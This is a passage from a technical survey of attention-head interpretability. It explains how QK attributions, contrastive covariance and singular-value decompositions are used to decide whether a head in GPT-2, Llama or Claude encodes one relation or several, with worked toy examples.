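However, two terms aren't always two relations in the ordinary sense. A head that matches "Mary" with "token after Mary" and "Sally" with "token after Sally" would have the same pattern of strong and weak entries, but most people would call both induction. The "Aunt Mary Sue" case is better evidence of two relations because one interaction concerns a particular word and the other a type of person. A researcher also has to make the table for one head at a time, because in a table that adds up several heads, each relation could belong to a different head.

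### Changing the features

A large term shows where the score came from, but the model's answer may not depend on it. Kamath and colleagues tested this on a simpler prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally".

To find the heads responsible, they first took each feature that moves from one token to another and multiplied each head's attention weight by how strongly its OV circuit turns the earlier feature into the later one. A small set of heads stood out, and their scores combined two heuristics, which were to attend to any name and to attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had set up the second heuristic by attending from the first "Sally" back to "Aunt", where a "first name" query feature matched a key feature for titles that come before a name.

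The researchers then scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the chosen heads, so the rest of the model received them unchanged. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

This is good evidence that the key feature matters, but it is weak evidence about any single head, because the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates, and they needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the others.

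Removing a key feature also doesn't test the pairing of features, because it removes a whole column of the table, including the key feature's interaction with the bias. To test one pair, a researcher would have to subtract only that pair's term from the score and check whether the attention and the answer change.

The French prompt for antonyms, where the model gives "grand" (large) as the opposite of "petit" (small), produced a similar result. In the heads that carry the information about "small", Kamath and colleagues found two notable interactions and concluded that the model mixes at least two mechanisms. When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict "petit" and similar words, such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. This would be expected if something else also makes the heads attend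 to "petit", although the second intervention may just have removed less of the signal.

### Errors, normalisation and position

The expansion is exact, but only the part made of features can be interpreted. Errors matter more here than in a study of outputs because they enter through both the query and the key. If the SAE captured 90% of what matters for the score at each token, the terms without errors would account for about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score. Partly for this reason, Kamath and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream of every layer. With the alternatives they tried, errors accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the results. Errors still prevented them from working out how the model had marked the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

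Normalisation also complicates the split. Most models rescale the residual stream before computing queries and keys, and the scale depends on everything at that position. A feature therefore contributes less when many others are active. Kamath and colleagues treat the rescaling as a fixed linear step for each example. The terms then still sum to the attention score, but they only approximate the effect of removing a feature, because removing it would also change the scale.

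Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate from the weights alone how a feature affects queries and keys in the next layer. Because they don't run the model on any text, they have no example from which to take the scale, so they normalise each feature direction by itself. They acknowledge that this differs from what the model does.

Rotary position embeddings make the weight of a feature pair depend on the distance between the tokens. "Mary" and "token after Mary" might interact strongly ten tokens apart and weakly at a thousand. Franco and colleagues use a method that keeps one $W_{QK}$ per head instead of a separate matrix for every distance. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* explains that the method moves the rotation (and any bias) into the token vectors. This requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to be numerically well behaved,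 which they were in the three small models tested. A single matrix is easier to analyse, but a feature's effect still varies with position because the rotation now applies to the feature's direction.

Position can matter even without rotation. If a text mentions several people with titles, the "Sally" token should attend to the title right before it, but matching "first name" with "title" doesn't explain why it attends to that one. Kamath and colleagues left this question open.

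### Competition between tokens

Attention depends only on the differences between scores, so the largest terms may not decide where the head attends. Suppose the text in the invented example also mentioned an "Aunt Jane". "Jane" would get the same 2.8 from the "name of aunt or uncle" column as "Sue" does, so that column would not affect how attention is split between them. Apart from errors, the whole difference would come from the 3.6 in the "token after Mary" column, which would give "Sue" about 37 times as much attention as "Jane". Both columns raise the score of "Sue" relative to a word like "sad".

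So making the same table for a competing token and subtracting it is often more informative. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every token, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out those that matter for the competition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule like "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" simply by scoring A higher. Studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal this rule.

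To deal with competition, Franco and colleagues rank contributions by their effect on the attention weight instead of the score. They remove the strongest contributions one by one, recomputing the softmax over the whole row each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The contributions come from the singular directions of $W_{QK}$, so the method needs no trained features. One could in principle apply the same ranking to pairs of SAE features.

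### From one example to a rule for the head

An explanation of one score may not hold for the next. In the year-and-newline head, for example, the attributions gave no sign of the cut-off at 1986. Head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small is another case. The strongest pairs in the "WebM" example all concerned the one word "Web", which suggests that a single matching token is enough. But Kissane and colleagues found that this head hardly attends unless at least two tokens match. (In the "WebM" text, the word "in" came before "Web" both times.)

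The reason for the attention can also change with the wording. Franco and colleagues studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small on sentences that introduce two people, one of whom gives something to the other. When the recipient was introduced second, the head mainly received a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient was introduced first, the head received more general cues about parallel structure, so an explanation based on one order would be wrong for the other.

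One remedy is to look at all pairs of features without reference to any example, but there are far too many. A common SAE for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million pairs for every head. Luger and colleagues use 10 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes 100 trillion pairs. Within a single example the number is manageable, since two tokens with 60 active features each give only 3,600 pairs.

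Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, reduced the number of feature pairs by starting from a head's output. They trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and looked for rules that predict when an output feature is active.

1. Take the 100 key features that most promote the output feature through the OV circuit.
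2. For each of these, take the 100 query features with which it interacts most strongly. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by their weights or by how much the output feature changes when the strength of the pair changes slightly.
4. Predict that the output feature is active whenever a text contains one of the top pairs.

In the simplest rules, which have the form "if … then", the output feature is active at "then" when "if" came earlier. About 100 such rules described most of the features well, though the predictions got worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the researchers compared the texts on which a feature was most active with random texts on which it was inactive. Few of the random texts would have been similar enough to make a rule wrongly predict that the feature was active.

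They also found rules that depend on a word being absent. One output feature is normally active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If "twitter" appears earlier in the text, it interacts with "com" even more strongly than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079). It draws attention away from "://" and slightly suppresses the output feature, so the feature becomes less active. Most output features had at least one such distractor, and in the first layer over a quarter did. When the researchers inserted the distracting word into texts, activity fell further with each copy. A person reading only the texts on which the feature is most active would miss this rule, because those texts don't contain "twitter".

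A few features depended on counts, such as one that was more active when "games" had occurred several times. The method misses relations where different features determine the attention and the output. For example, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position, then output the information that this token is an adjective. Step 1 would select the adjective feature, even though it did not affect where the head attended.

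In 2024, researchers tried using training to find which pairs matter. They worked on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small and first trained two sets of 2,400 features, one for queries and one for keys. The main goal was to reproduce the attention patterns, so the features did not have to describe most of the variation in queries and keys, which only affects scores so low that the softmax turns them into weights near zero.

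They then listed the interaction weights of all feature pairs in all 12 heads of a layer, about 69 million in total, and trained a mask over them. The training penalised every pair that the mask kept, so a pair remained only if the attention pattern got worse without it. The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 pairs in each layer, less than 0.1%, and the patterns stayed close to the originals. That percentage overstates the sparsity, because 80% to 95% of the features had gone permanently inactive during training. Among pairs of live features, the mask removed 80% to 90%.

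Some of the surviving pairs were easy to understand. In layer 10, two heads known to attend to names shared the same strongest pair, which had a key feature for names. Other query features interacted with this key feature, including one for titles such as those before a surname. In a table with query features as rows and key features as columns, these pairs would be several strong entries in one column. A single column has rank 1 no matter how many rows it has, so a long list of surviving pairs can still amount to one relation with several triggers. The researchers could not make sense of many other pairs.

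## Finding a separate subspace for each relation

The quality of SAE features limits any explanation based on them. A researcher who already suspects that a head encodes a particular relation can look directly for the dimensions of the head that encode it. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called contrastive covariance, which requires no SAE or training. It uses only examples in which the relation is present or absent while everything else stays the same.

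### Subtracting two covariances

The method works on a head's queries and keys, so every vector has only $d_{head}$ numbers.

1. Choose a relation and collect many queries $q$.
2. For each query, find a key $k^+$ that matches it on the relation and a key $k^-$ that doesn't. The two keys should agree in every other respect.
3. Multiply every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key, which gives the matrix $q k^\top$. Average these matrices separately for the two kinds of key, to get $C^+$ and $C^-$. (Lee and colleagues call them covariances, although they don't subtract the means.)
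4. Subtract one from the other: $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$.
5. Take the singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^\top$, and count how many singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. This count is the relation's rank, the number of dimensions it uses. That many columns of $U$ span the relation's subspace for queries, and the matching columns of $V$ span its subspace for keys.

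For example, suppose a two-dimensional head stores two properties of each token, one per coordinate, and each property is either +1 or −1. Take the query (1, 1) and the keys (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which differ only in the first property. Subtracting their matrices gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand column is zero because both keys have the same second property. The 2 at the bottom left is an unwanted link between the query's second property and the key's first. It becomes −2 for queries whose two properties have opposite signs, so it averages to zero over many queries if the properties are independent. Only the 2 at the top left remains, so the relation has rank 1, with the direction (1, 0) for both queries and keys.

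If the two properties agree in 75% of the queries, the unwanted entry averages 1 instead of 0. The rank is still 1 and the key direction is still (1, 0), but the query direction becomes (0.89, 0.45), which leans towards the second property. We therefore have to balance the queries as well as match the keys.

The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ are a useful check because they add up to the average difference in score between matching and non-matching keys. In the example this difference is 2, since a match adds 1 to the score and a mismatch subtracts 1. A singular value $\sigma$ with directions $u$ and $v$ contributes $\sigma\,(u \cdot v)$ to the sum, which is zero if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, however large $\sigma$ is. The queries and keys then carry information about the relation that doesn't affect the attention on average.

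### A toy head with known properties

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on their toy heads, which pick one item out of sixteen by matching two hidden properties. Each item had one of ten labels, and the head had to output the label of the matching item. The items and the query encoded the same properties in different random directions, so the head had to learn which directions corresponded. Most heads were right 99% of the time. In the version with continuous properties and $d_{head} = 8$, accuracy was about 85%.

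The method recovered the correct ranks, $r_1$ and $r_2$, as long as $r_1 + r_2$ stayed below $d_{head}$. Lee and colleagues also give the condition as "at most $d_{head}$", so it is unclear what happens when $r_1 + r_2$ equals $d_{head}$. In one head with 16 dimensions, the first property consisted of three independent signs. When the researchers projected the queries and keys onto the subspace recovered for that property, the points formed the eight corners of a cube, and queries and keys with the same three signs fell on the same corner.

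A subspace found this way might still have no effect on attention, so they ran a swap test. They took the keys of the right item, $k_a$, and of another item, $k_b$, and exchanged only the parts that lie in the subspace:

$$\tilde{k}_a = k_a + VV^\top (k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde{k}_b = k_b + VV^\top (k_a - k_b).$$

Swapping the subspaces of both properties moved all the attention from the right item to the other one. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention. This control gets weaker as $r_1 + r_2$ approaches $d_{head}$, because swapping a random subspace that fills most of the head exchanges nearly the whole key.

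Recovery fails under QK superposition, when the properties together need more dimensions than the head has. The subtraction still cancels the other property, whatever the size of the head, but the two properties' subspaces now overlap. For example, two five-dimensional subspaces of an eight-dimensional head must share at least two dimensions, so a swap meant for one property also alters the other. The toy heads also compressed the properties, and the recovered ranks no longer matched the true ones.

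In a real model, nobody knows the true rank, and a low measured rank could mean either compression or a simple relation. To help distinguish the two, one can compute contrasts for several relations in the same head and measure how much their subspaces overlap.

The rank also doesn't measure the number of relations. Toy heads with enough capacity match each component separately, so the three signs formed one "property" only because the researchers defined them that way. Lee and colleagues point out that such definitions may not correspond to the units a model uses.

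### Semantic categories in Llama 3.1 8B

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose heads have 128 dimensions. They began with filter heads, which other researchers described in 2025. When a prompt contains a list of items followed by a request for those in one category, such as fruits, these heads attend to the matching items.

The researchers wrote 2,000 such prompts and chose the three heads with the highest ratio of attention on the requested items to attention on the rest. They took the query from the last token of each prompt, the matching keys from items of the requested category, and the non-matching keys from all other items.

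The contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1 and so gave one direction. In the space spanned by these five directions, the keys formed a cluster for each category, and the queries formed clusters in the same arrangement. With 13 categories, related ones such as countries, states and cities were close together.

The rank of 1 is weaker evidence of a simple relation than it seems. All the queries in one contrast ask for the same category, so they are probably very similar. If they were identical, $\Delta C$ would be that query multiplied by the average difference between two groups of keys, which has rank 1 whatever the head does. The lists are also less controlled than the toy data, because fruits and vehicles differ in many ways.

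The swap test is more convincing. In each of 1,000 test prompts, the researchers took an item in the requested category and an item in another category, and swapped the five-dimensional parts of their keys. This moved far more attention to the other item than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also rely on something outside the five directions.

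### Order and word identity in the same head

The second test comes closer to showing two relations in one head. Each prompt places nine objects in nine boxes, for example the jam in box Z, and then asks which box holds the jam. Earlier research found that models can solve this in at least two ways. They can use order, so if the jam was the second object mentioned, they pick the second box mentioned. Or they can use word identity and look for the box that came with the word "jam". Both methods lead to the same box, so the attention pattern doesn't show which one a head uses.

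Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Lee and colleagues built a separate contrast for each relation from 3,000 prompts.

- **Order:** The prompts always contained the same objects in shuffled order and always asked about the same one. The matching key came from the box in the same place in the sequence as that object, and the non-matching keys came from the other boxes.
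- **Word identity:** The researchers copied each prompt and replaced the object in question, for example "jam" with "pen", both where the text mentions it and in the question. They compared the key of its box in the original with the key of the box in the copy. The order was the same in both, so only the word differed.

The contrast for order usually had rank 2 or 3, and the contrast for word identity usually had rank 9 or 10. When the researchers varied the number of objects used to build the contrasts, the ranks levelled off once there were enough objects. This suggests that the rank of 9 reflects the head rather than the use of nine objects in the prompts.

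The order contrast does not fully isolate order. The box in the matching place is always the box of the object in question, so one of the contrast's directions could represent that particular word. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by running the swap test on questions about other objects.

In these tests, swapping either subspace alone moved some of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The heads therefore use both relations, and neither accounts for all the attention. Order and word identity both help to find the same box, so using both doesn't make the heads polysemantic.

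When the researchers ran a principal component analysis directly on the queries and keys, the first few components showed the order of the objects but not where the head encodes word identity, which takes up more dimensions. A survey based on plots could easily have missed the encoding of word identity.

### Dividing a score between overlapping relations

Once a researcher has a subspace for each relation, it is possible to calculate how much of a particular score comes from each. The score is linear in the query, so splitting the query also splits the score. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the projections onto the query subspaces of the two relations. Lee and colleagues divide the query into

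$$q_1 = P_1 q, \qquad q_2 = P_2 (q - q_1), \qquad q_{rest} = q - q_1 - q_2,$$

and take the dot product of each part with the key. (They also divide by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, as the model does.)

In one prompt analysed this way, the head seemed to rely more on word identity than on order, but this could be because word identity has more dimensions. The split also revealed partial mistakes that the softmax would hide. Order contributed to the score of one wrong box, and word identity to the score of another. Part of the scores came from neither subspace and remained unexplained.

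If the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which relation comes first, because the shared part counts toward the first one. Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 1), so the score is 2. Relation A has the direction (1, 0) and relation B has the direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Removed first | Score from A | Score from B | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 | 2 |
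| B | 0.16 | 1.96 | −0.12 | 2 |

Relation A accounts for half of the score in the first row and 8% in the second, although the head is the same. There is also a remainder of −0.12, although the two directions span the whole plane and should leave no remainder. This remainder arises because removing the second relation puts back a little of the first.

We can avoid the choice by solving for both relations at once. The query equals 0.25 times A's direction plus 1.25 times B's, which gives A a score of 0.25 and B a score of 1.75, with no remainder. The result doesn't depend on the order, but it becomes unstable when the two directions are nearly parallel, because tiny changes in the query produce large contributions of opposite sign.

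Lee and colleagues removed order first because it has fewer dimensions. Also reporting the split with word identity removed first, along with the overlap between the subspaces, would be more informative. In a head with 128 dimensions, a random direction has on average about 8% of its squared length in any given ten-dimensional subspace. An overlap well above that would mean the division between order and word identity is partly arbitrary.

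### An illustrative test of syntax against similarity

The same approach could separate being the object of a verb from being related to it in meaning, which the earlier tests for named relations did not do. The two relations often coincide, so contrasts taken from ordinary text would be unbalanced. The following hypothetical design, with invented numbers, varies grammar and meaning independently for the verb "sailed".

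| | Related to sailing | Unrelated to sailing |
|---|---|---|
| Object of "sailed" | She painted the yacht that Anna sailed | She painted the piano that Anna sailed |
| Not its object | She painted the yacht before Anna sailed | She painted the piano before Anna sailed |

In all four sentences, the noun comes three words before "sailed". The two rows differ only in one word, "that" or "before". (A parser would label "that" as the object of "sailed", but "that" stands for the noun.)

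The test needs a model like BERT. In a text generator, the key of "yacht" would be identical in both rows, because the mask hides the words after it. All the information about grammar would then have to be in the query.

1. Take the queries from "sailed" in the two sentences with "that".
2. Pair them with the noun's key from each of the four sentences, and average $q k^\top$ for each sentence type.
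3. For the object contrast, subtract the average of the bottom row from the average of the top row.
4. For the meaning contrast, subtract the average of the right-hand column from the average of the left-hand one.
5. Compare the subspaces that the two contrasts produce.

The last step is necessary because you can't tell from scores alone whether a head encodes two relations. The two imaginary heads in the next table give identical scores, although the query is (2, 1) in head A and (1, 0) in head B.

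| Noun | Score | Key in head A | Key in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, related | 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Object, unrelated | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Not object, related | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Not object, unrelated | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In head A, being an object changes the key by (1, 0) on average, and being related changes it by (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so the head represents grammar and meaning separately. In head B, the changes are (2, 0) and (1, 0), which lie along the same line. That head may represent a single graded relation, something like "a likely thing to sail", that depends on both grammar and meaning.

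For subspaces with more than one dimension, the singular values of $V_{object}^\top V_{meaning}$ measure the overlap. A value near 1 means the two subspaces share a direction, and if all the values are near 0, they are perpendicular.

The four sentence types also show whether the relations' effects on the score are additive. To check, we take the score of the related object, subtract the scores of the unrelated object and the related non-object, and add the score of the noun that is neither related nor an object. In the table this gives 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the effects are additive. If the head gave a high score only to nouns that met both conditions, the result would be well above zero.

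A single verb isn't enough, because the queries from "sailed" would all be similar. Both contrasts would then have a rank close to 1 and nearly the same query direction, as with the categories in Llama. Adding "played" would vary the queries. It would also make "piano" the related noun and "yacht" the unrelated one, so each noun would be related as often as unrelated, and properties of the nouns themselves would cancel out. Measuring the rank would require many more verbs.

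A head may treat odd sentences, such as those about sailing a piano, differently from normal text. The best check would be to swap the object parts of two keys in natural sentences, with verbs and nouns that did not appear in the contrasts. The swap should change how attention depends on grammar and leave the effect of meaning mostly intact.

### Searching without a chosen relation

Contrastive covariance can only find relations that someone has already thought of, a limitation Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The alternative is to decompose the head's own matrix, $W_{QK}$, into singular directions and work out what each one responds to. This approach rests on a hypothesis from Franco and Crovella's *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). If a head responds to features that lie in a pair of small subspaces, only a few of the singular terms in its score should be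 large when those features are present.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) turned this into a method for finding the features responsible for a head's attention. The paper's slides, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define the goal as finding the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components writing to it, without which the attention would not have happened.

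There is good evidence that few terms matter in any one case. Franco and colleagues examined heads in Pythia-160M that help complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. Typically, one to four singular directions accounted for how far a token's score exceeded the average of the others. When they rotated the directions at random but kept the singular values, the scores no longer reduced to a few large terms, so the pattern depends on the particular directions and not just on a few large singular values.

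The directions that matter are often among the weakest. In several of the Pythia heads, the largest contributions came from directions with small singular values. In head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues found that the seventh strongest of 64 directions separated names from action words, and that the 28th corresponded to named entities. Keeping only the strongest few directions would have discarded at least one of these.

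Even when the decomposition has only a few large terms, each term may not be a single relation, because singular directions are always perpendicular and the directions of two relations may not be. Suppose a head responds equally to relations A and B from the scoring example, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) on both the query and the key side. The decomposition returns the directions (0.89, 0.45), with strength 1.6, and (0.45, −0.89), with strength 0.4. The first lies halfway between A and B and the second points along their difference, so neither corresponds to a relation. The decomposition may also fail to recover perpendicular relations if they are equally strong, because any rotation of the two directions is then equally valid. A balanced contrast avoids both problems because it finds the subspace of each relation separately.

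Franco and colleagues proved that singular directions line up with features when a head has one relevant pair of features and the model's features are spread evenly over all directions. In their toy model, the singular directions also lined up with the 20 pairs of features, apparently because training made the relevant features nearly perpendicular. In a language model, training is less free to move the features a head uses, because many other components use them too.

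To test less favourable conditions, they froze the toy model's features and distorted them until their spread was about as uneven as that of SAE features in GPT-2 Small. The average cosine similarity between the relevant features and their best-matching singular directions stayed above 0.75, where 1 is perfect alignment. However, the relevant features were perpendicular before the distortion, so the experiment provides little evidence about relations that overlap to begin with.

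The researchers also gave heads with five dimensions up to ten feature pairs to detect. The strongest pairs each had their own singular direction, and the weakest all shared the last one. The head couldn't distinguish these weak pairs, so it could respond to a feature from one together with a feature from another. The two properties in Lee and colleagues' heads were equally important, which may be why the interference there was not confined to a few weak components.

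In language models, many singular directions have no clear description. When tracing individual prompts, Franco and colleagues split each head's input into signals, where a signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. They asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, then had a judge model apply the description to those texts and to random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strongest texts than for the random ones. By this measure, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The test is lenient because a vague description can pass it. The signals that failed may come from mixed directions, but they may also represent something that a short description can't capture.

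Ahmad and colleagues used training to select the singular directions that matter for a task. When they kept about 9% of the directions in GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLPs, accuracy at completing a sentence with the right name fell from 79% to 70%. Their method can strengthen or weaken a singular direction but can't rotate it, so it can't correct a direction that mixes two relations. They suggest allowing small rotations in future work.

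Researchers have used the same decomposition on vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens. According to Franco and colleagues, Pan and colleagues proposed treating each pair of singular directions as a pair of interacting features in 2024. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), Doshi, Fel and colleagues added a way to check what kind of information each pair uses. They average the vectors at each patch position over many images to get the part due to position, and treat what remains of each vector as content. They then measure how much of each singular term comes from content interacting with content, position with position, or one with the other.

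They analysed two 12-layer models on 5,000 images. Most singular directions and most heads specialised in one kind of interaction. Some directions combined content and position, for example by responding to an object part in a particular area of the image. They separated content from position well, since a probe trained on the content part could predict a patch's position no better than chance.

This labelling could also be useful for language models, because position is a common confound in tests for syntax. It would not separate syntax from similarity, though, because both would mostly count as content, so a singular direction that mixed the two could still look perfectly specialised.

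## Deciding whether a head has one general relation or several

Suppose a head attends from "Tuesday" to an earlier "Monday" and from "March" to an earlier "February". We could describe this as two relations, one for days and one for months, or as a single relation, "is the next item in a sequence". We could also treat every pair of days as a separate relation, or use a description as broad as "is related to", which would cover most heads in the model. The number of relations in a head therefore depends partly on how broadly we describe them.

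Two heads in GPT-2 Small are borderline for this reason. Head 8.1, which copies prepositions, is one of the 14 heads that Kissane and colleagues considered plausibly monosemantic. We could count each preposition as a separate relation, but "copy an earlier preposition" is short and rules out a lot, since it predicts that the head ignores nouns and verbs. It also predicts that the head copies rarer prepositions such as "beneath", which would be easy to check.

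Head 5.10, the possible "context" head, is harder to classify. The description "makes words from the current context more likely" covers all ten of its features, but it would also fit many other heads.

Describing a relation too narrowly is a different mistake from missing a second relation. If a researcher names a head after weekdays and later finds that it handles months in the same way, the head still has one relation, but its name was too narrow. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms, so it is a better candidate for a head with two relations.

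### Four tests

Since wording alone can't settle the matter, a researcher can ask four questions about the head itself.

- Does one description predict what the head does in new cases, including cases where it should not attend?
- Do the different cases use the same query and key directions?
- Does the OV circuit do the same thing each time?
- Is it possible to remove one case without affecting the others?

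A description can partly pass the prediction test. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. These heads attend to the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. The researchers found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough for this, and guessed that these encode "Nth item in a list". They tested this by changing the prompts. Different punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. With random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss in performance. With numbers, the model did the task badly and the heads didn't seem to help. They concluded that the heads combine a fairly general feature for list position with one that is specific to the usual letters.

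One can test for shared directions by moving a query from one case to another. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, using heads in Llama-70B that pick items out of a list. They located 79 such heads using only questions about object categories, such as "find the fruit". They then inserted the heads' queries from one prompt into another with a different list and question, and checked whether the model chose the item that fitted the original question.

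| Items selected by | Share of cases where the model followed the inserted queries |
|---|---|
| Object category | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Landmark's country | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhyme | 4.1% |

Heads identified using fruits and vehicles also select people by profession, but they don't select words by sound. "Selects items by meaning" fits these results better than "selects objects" or "selects anything". The scores for nationalities and landmarks rose by about 10 percentage points when the prompt encouraged the model to recall the relevant facts, so part of the shortfall arose because the keys lacked that information. But the researchers inserted the queries of all 79 heads together. Some heads might handle objects and others professions, so the test doesn't show that any single head has the general relation.

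The successor head allows a similar test on the output side. Gould and colleagues found features in its input that represent the last digit of a number, and the same features appear in words such as "fifth" and "February". When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Such substitutions worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, counting only changes to a larger digit. They failed for days and letters. The head therefore seems to use one mechanism for much of succession, but perhaps not all of it.

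The OV circuit gives weaker evidence. Many heads copy what they attend to, so a head could copy in two cases but attend for unrelated reasons. A clear difference in what the head writes is more informative, because two different outputs are hard to describe as one behaviour.

Deleting a direction from the queries can help show whether a head has one relation or several, but the result can also mislead. If deleting the direction for one case also stops the other cases, they share that direction. They may be one relation, or the head may have had so few dimensions that separate relations had to overlap. If only one case stops, we still can't conclude that there were several relations. An induction head could stop matching "Web" and still use one general relation to match every other word.

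### One relation with many directions

Induction is an example of a single rule that needs many directions, because the head has to tell one word from another. The extreme case is a head whose $W_{QK}$ is the identity matrix. Its score is the dot product of the two residual stream vectors, so it rewards any feature that both tokens share. One sentence describes this rule completely, yet its rank is as high as it can be. (A real head can only approximate it, because its rank is limited to $d_{head}$.)

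In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found "concordance" and "discordance" heads that may work roughly as follows. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, concordance heads attend from "yellow" to "banana". The same heads attend from "23" to "5" when the question is whether 18 + 5 = 23. Discordance heads attend when the statement is false, for example when the question calls the banana red. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no.

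The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tended to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that any feature tends to raise the score when both tokens have it. Checking colours and checking sums would then be two instances of one relation, although they use different features and a researcher could probably remove one without the other. Kamath and colleagues say that the range of properties these heads can check is still unknown.

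### The answer selection head

The most detailed attempt to decide whether a head has one relation or several concerns another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath and colleagues first found it among the heads that answer multiple-choice questions. A query feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" interacted with a key feature for "correct answer", and the head copied the letter. The query's bias also interacted with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads had some tendency to attend to correct answers regardless of context.

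Luger and colleagues then examined this head, which they call the answer selection head, on a broad sample of text. They found that it helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying which entity the text is about to mention. Answering multiple choice questions is one instance of this, as are labeling the sentiment of a text and continuing a dialogue between two speakers.

Plots of the head's activations did not show whether these are separate behaviours. The line-width head had shown three clusters, but here the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. The researchers therefore used QK attribution. In every example they examined, the key had a feature for content the model had marked as relevant, and the query had a feature for being about to produce content with that mark. The OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended token.

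The features themselves were different each time. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head might have one relation or many that follow the same template.

To investigate this, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that the same weights mapped to a similar direction. The closest ones all marked some kind of relevant content, though not specifically for multiple choice. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head's weights must bring them together. The same was true of the query features. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely connected to a year feature were all about years.

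A small invented example shows how weights can do this. Let three perpendicular features be (1, 0, 0) for "correct answer", (0, 1, 0) for "sentiment label" and (0, 0, 1) for "year", and let the key weights be

$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The keys are then (1, 0), (0.9, 0.3) and (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the first two is 0.95, so almost any query that attends to correct answers will also attend to sentiment labels. The key for years is still perpendicular to the key for correct answers.

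Because the researchers searched 10 million features, some would be close to the target by chance. In a head with 128 dimensions, the closest of 10 million random directions would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.45 with the target. The stronger evidence is that the closest features share a theme, which chance would not explain.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. They also lack a description precise enough for a person or a model to go through many examples and flag those that don't fit, so they can only observe that a small sample matches a loose template.

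They suspect that the head has a single high-rank behaviour, which may be impossible to reduce to a few directions. This is consistent with the similar keys only if they are close but not identical. If the weights mapped every kind of relevant content to the same direction, one dimension would be enough. The keys probably share a component that marks content as relevant and have other components that distinguish kinds of relevance.

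It would also be useful to score the multiple-choice query against the sentiment key, even though the two never occur together in text. The existing comparison only matches keys with keys and queries with queries. A high score would show that the head responds to relevant content in general. A low score would be harder to interpret, since a single rule that requires the two marks to match would also produce it.

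### A head that matches rhymes

The head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" also does ordinary induction. At the end of "I'm", it attends to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". Luger and colleagues treat both as induction, with a looser match for rhyme. The OV circuit supports this, because it copies the line break in the rhyme example as an ordinary induction head would. Only the QK circuit differs, by matching a vowel sound instead of a word.

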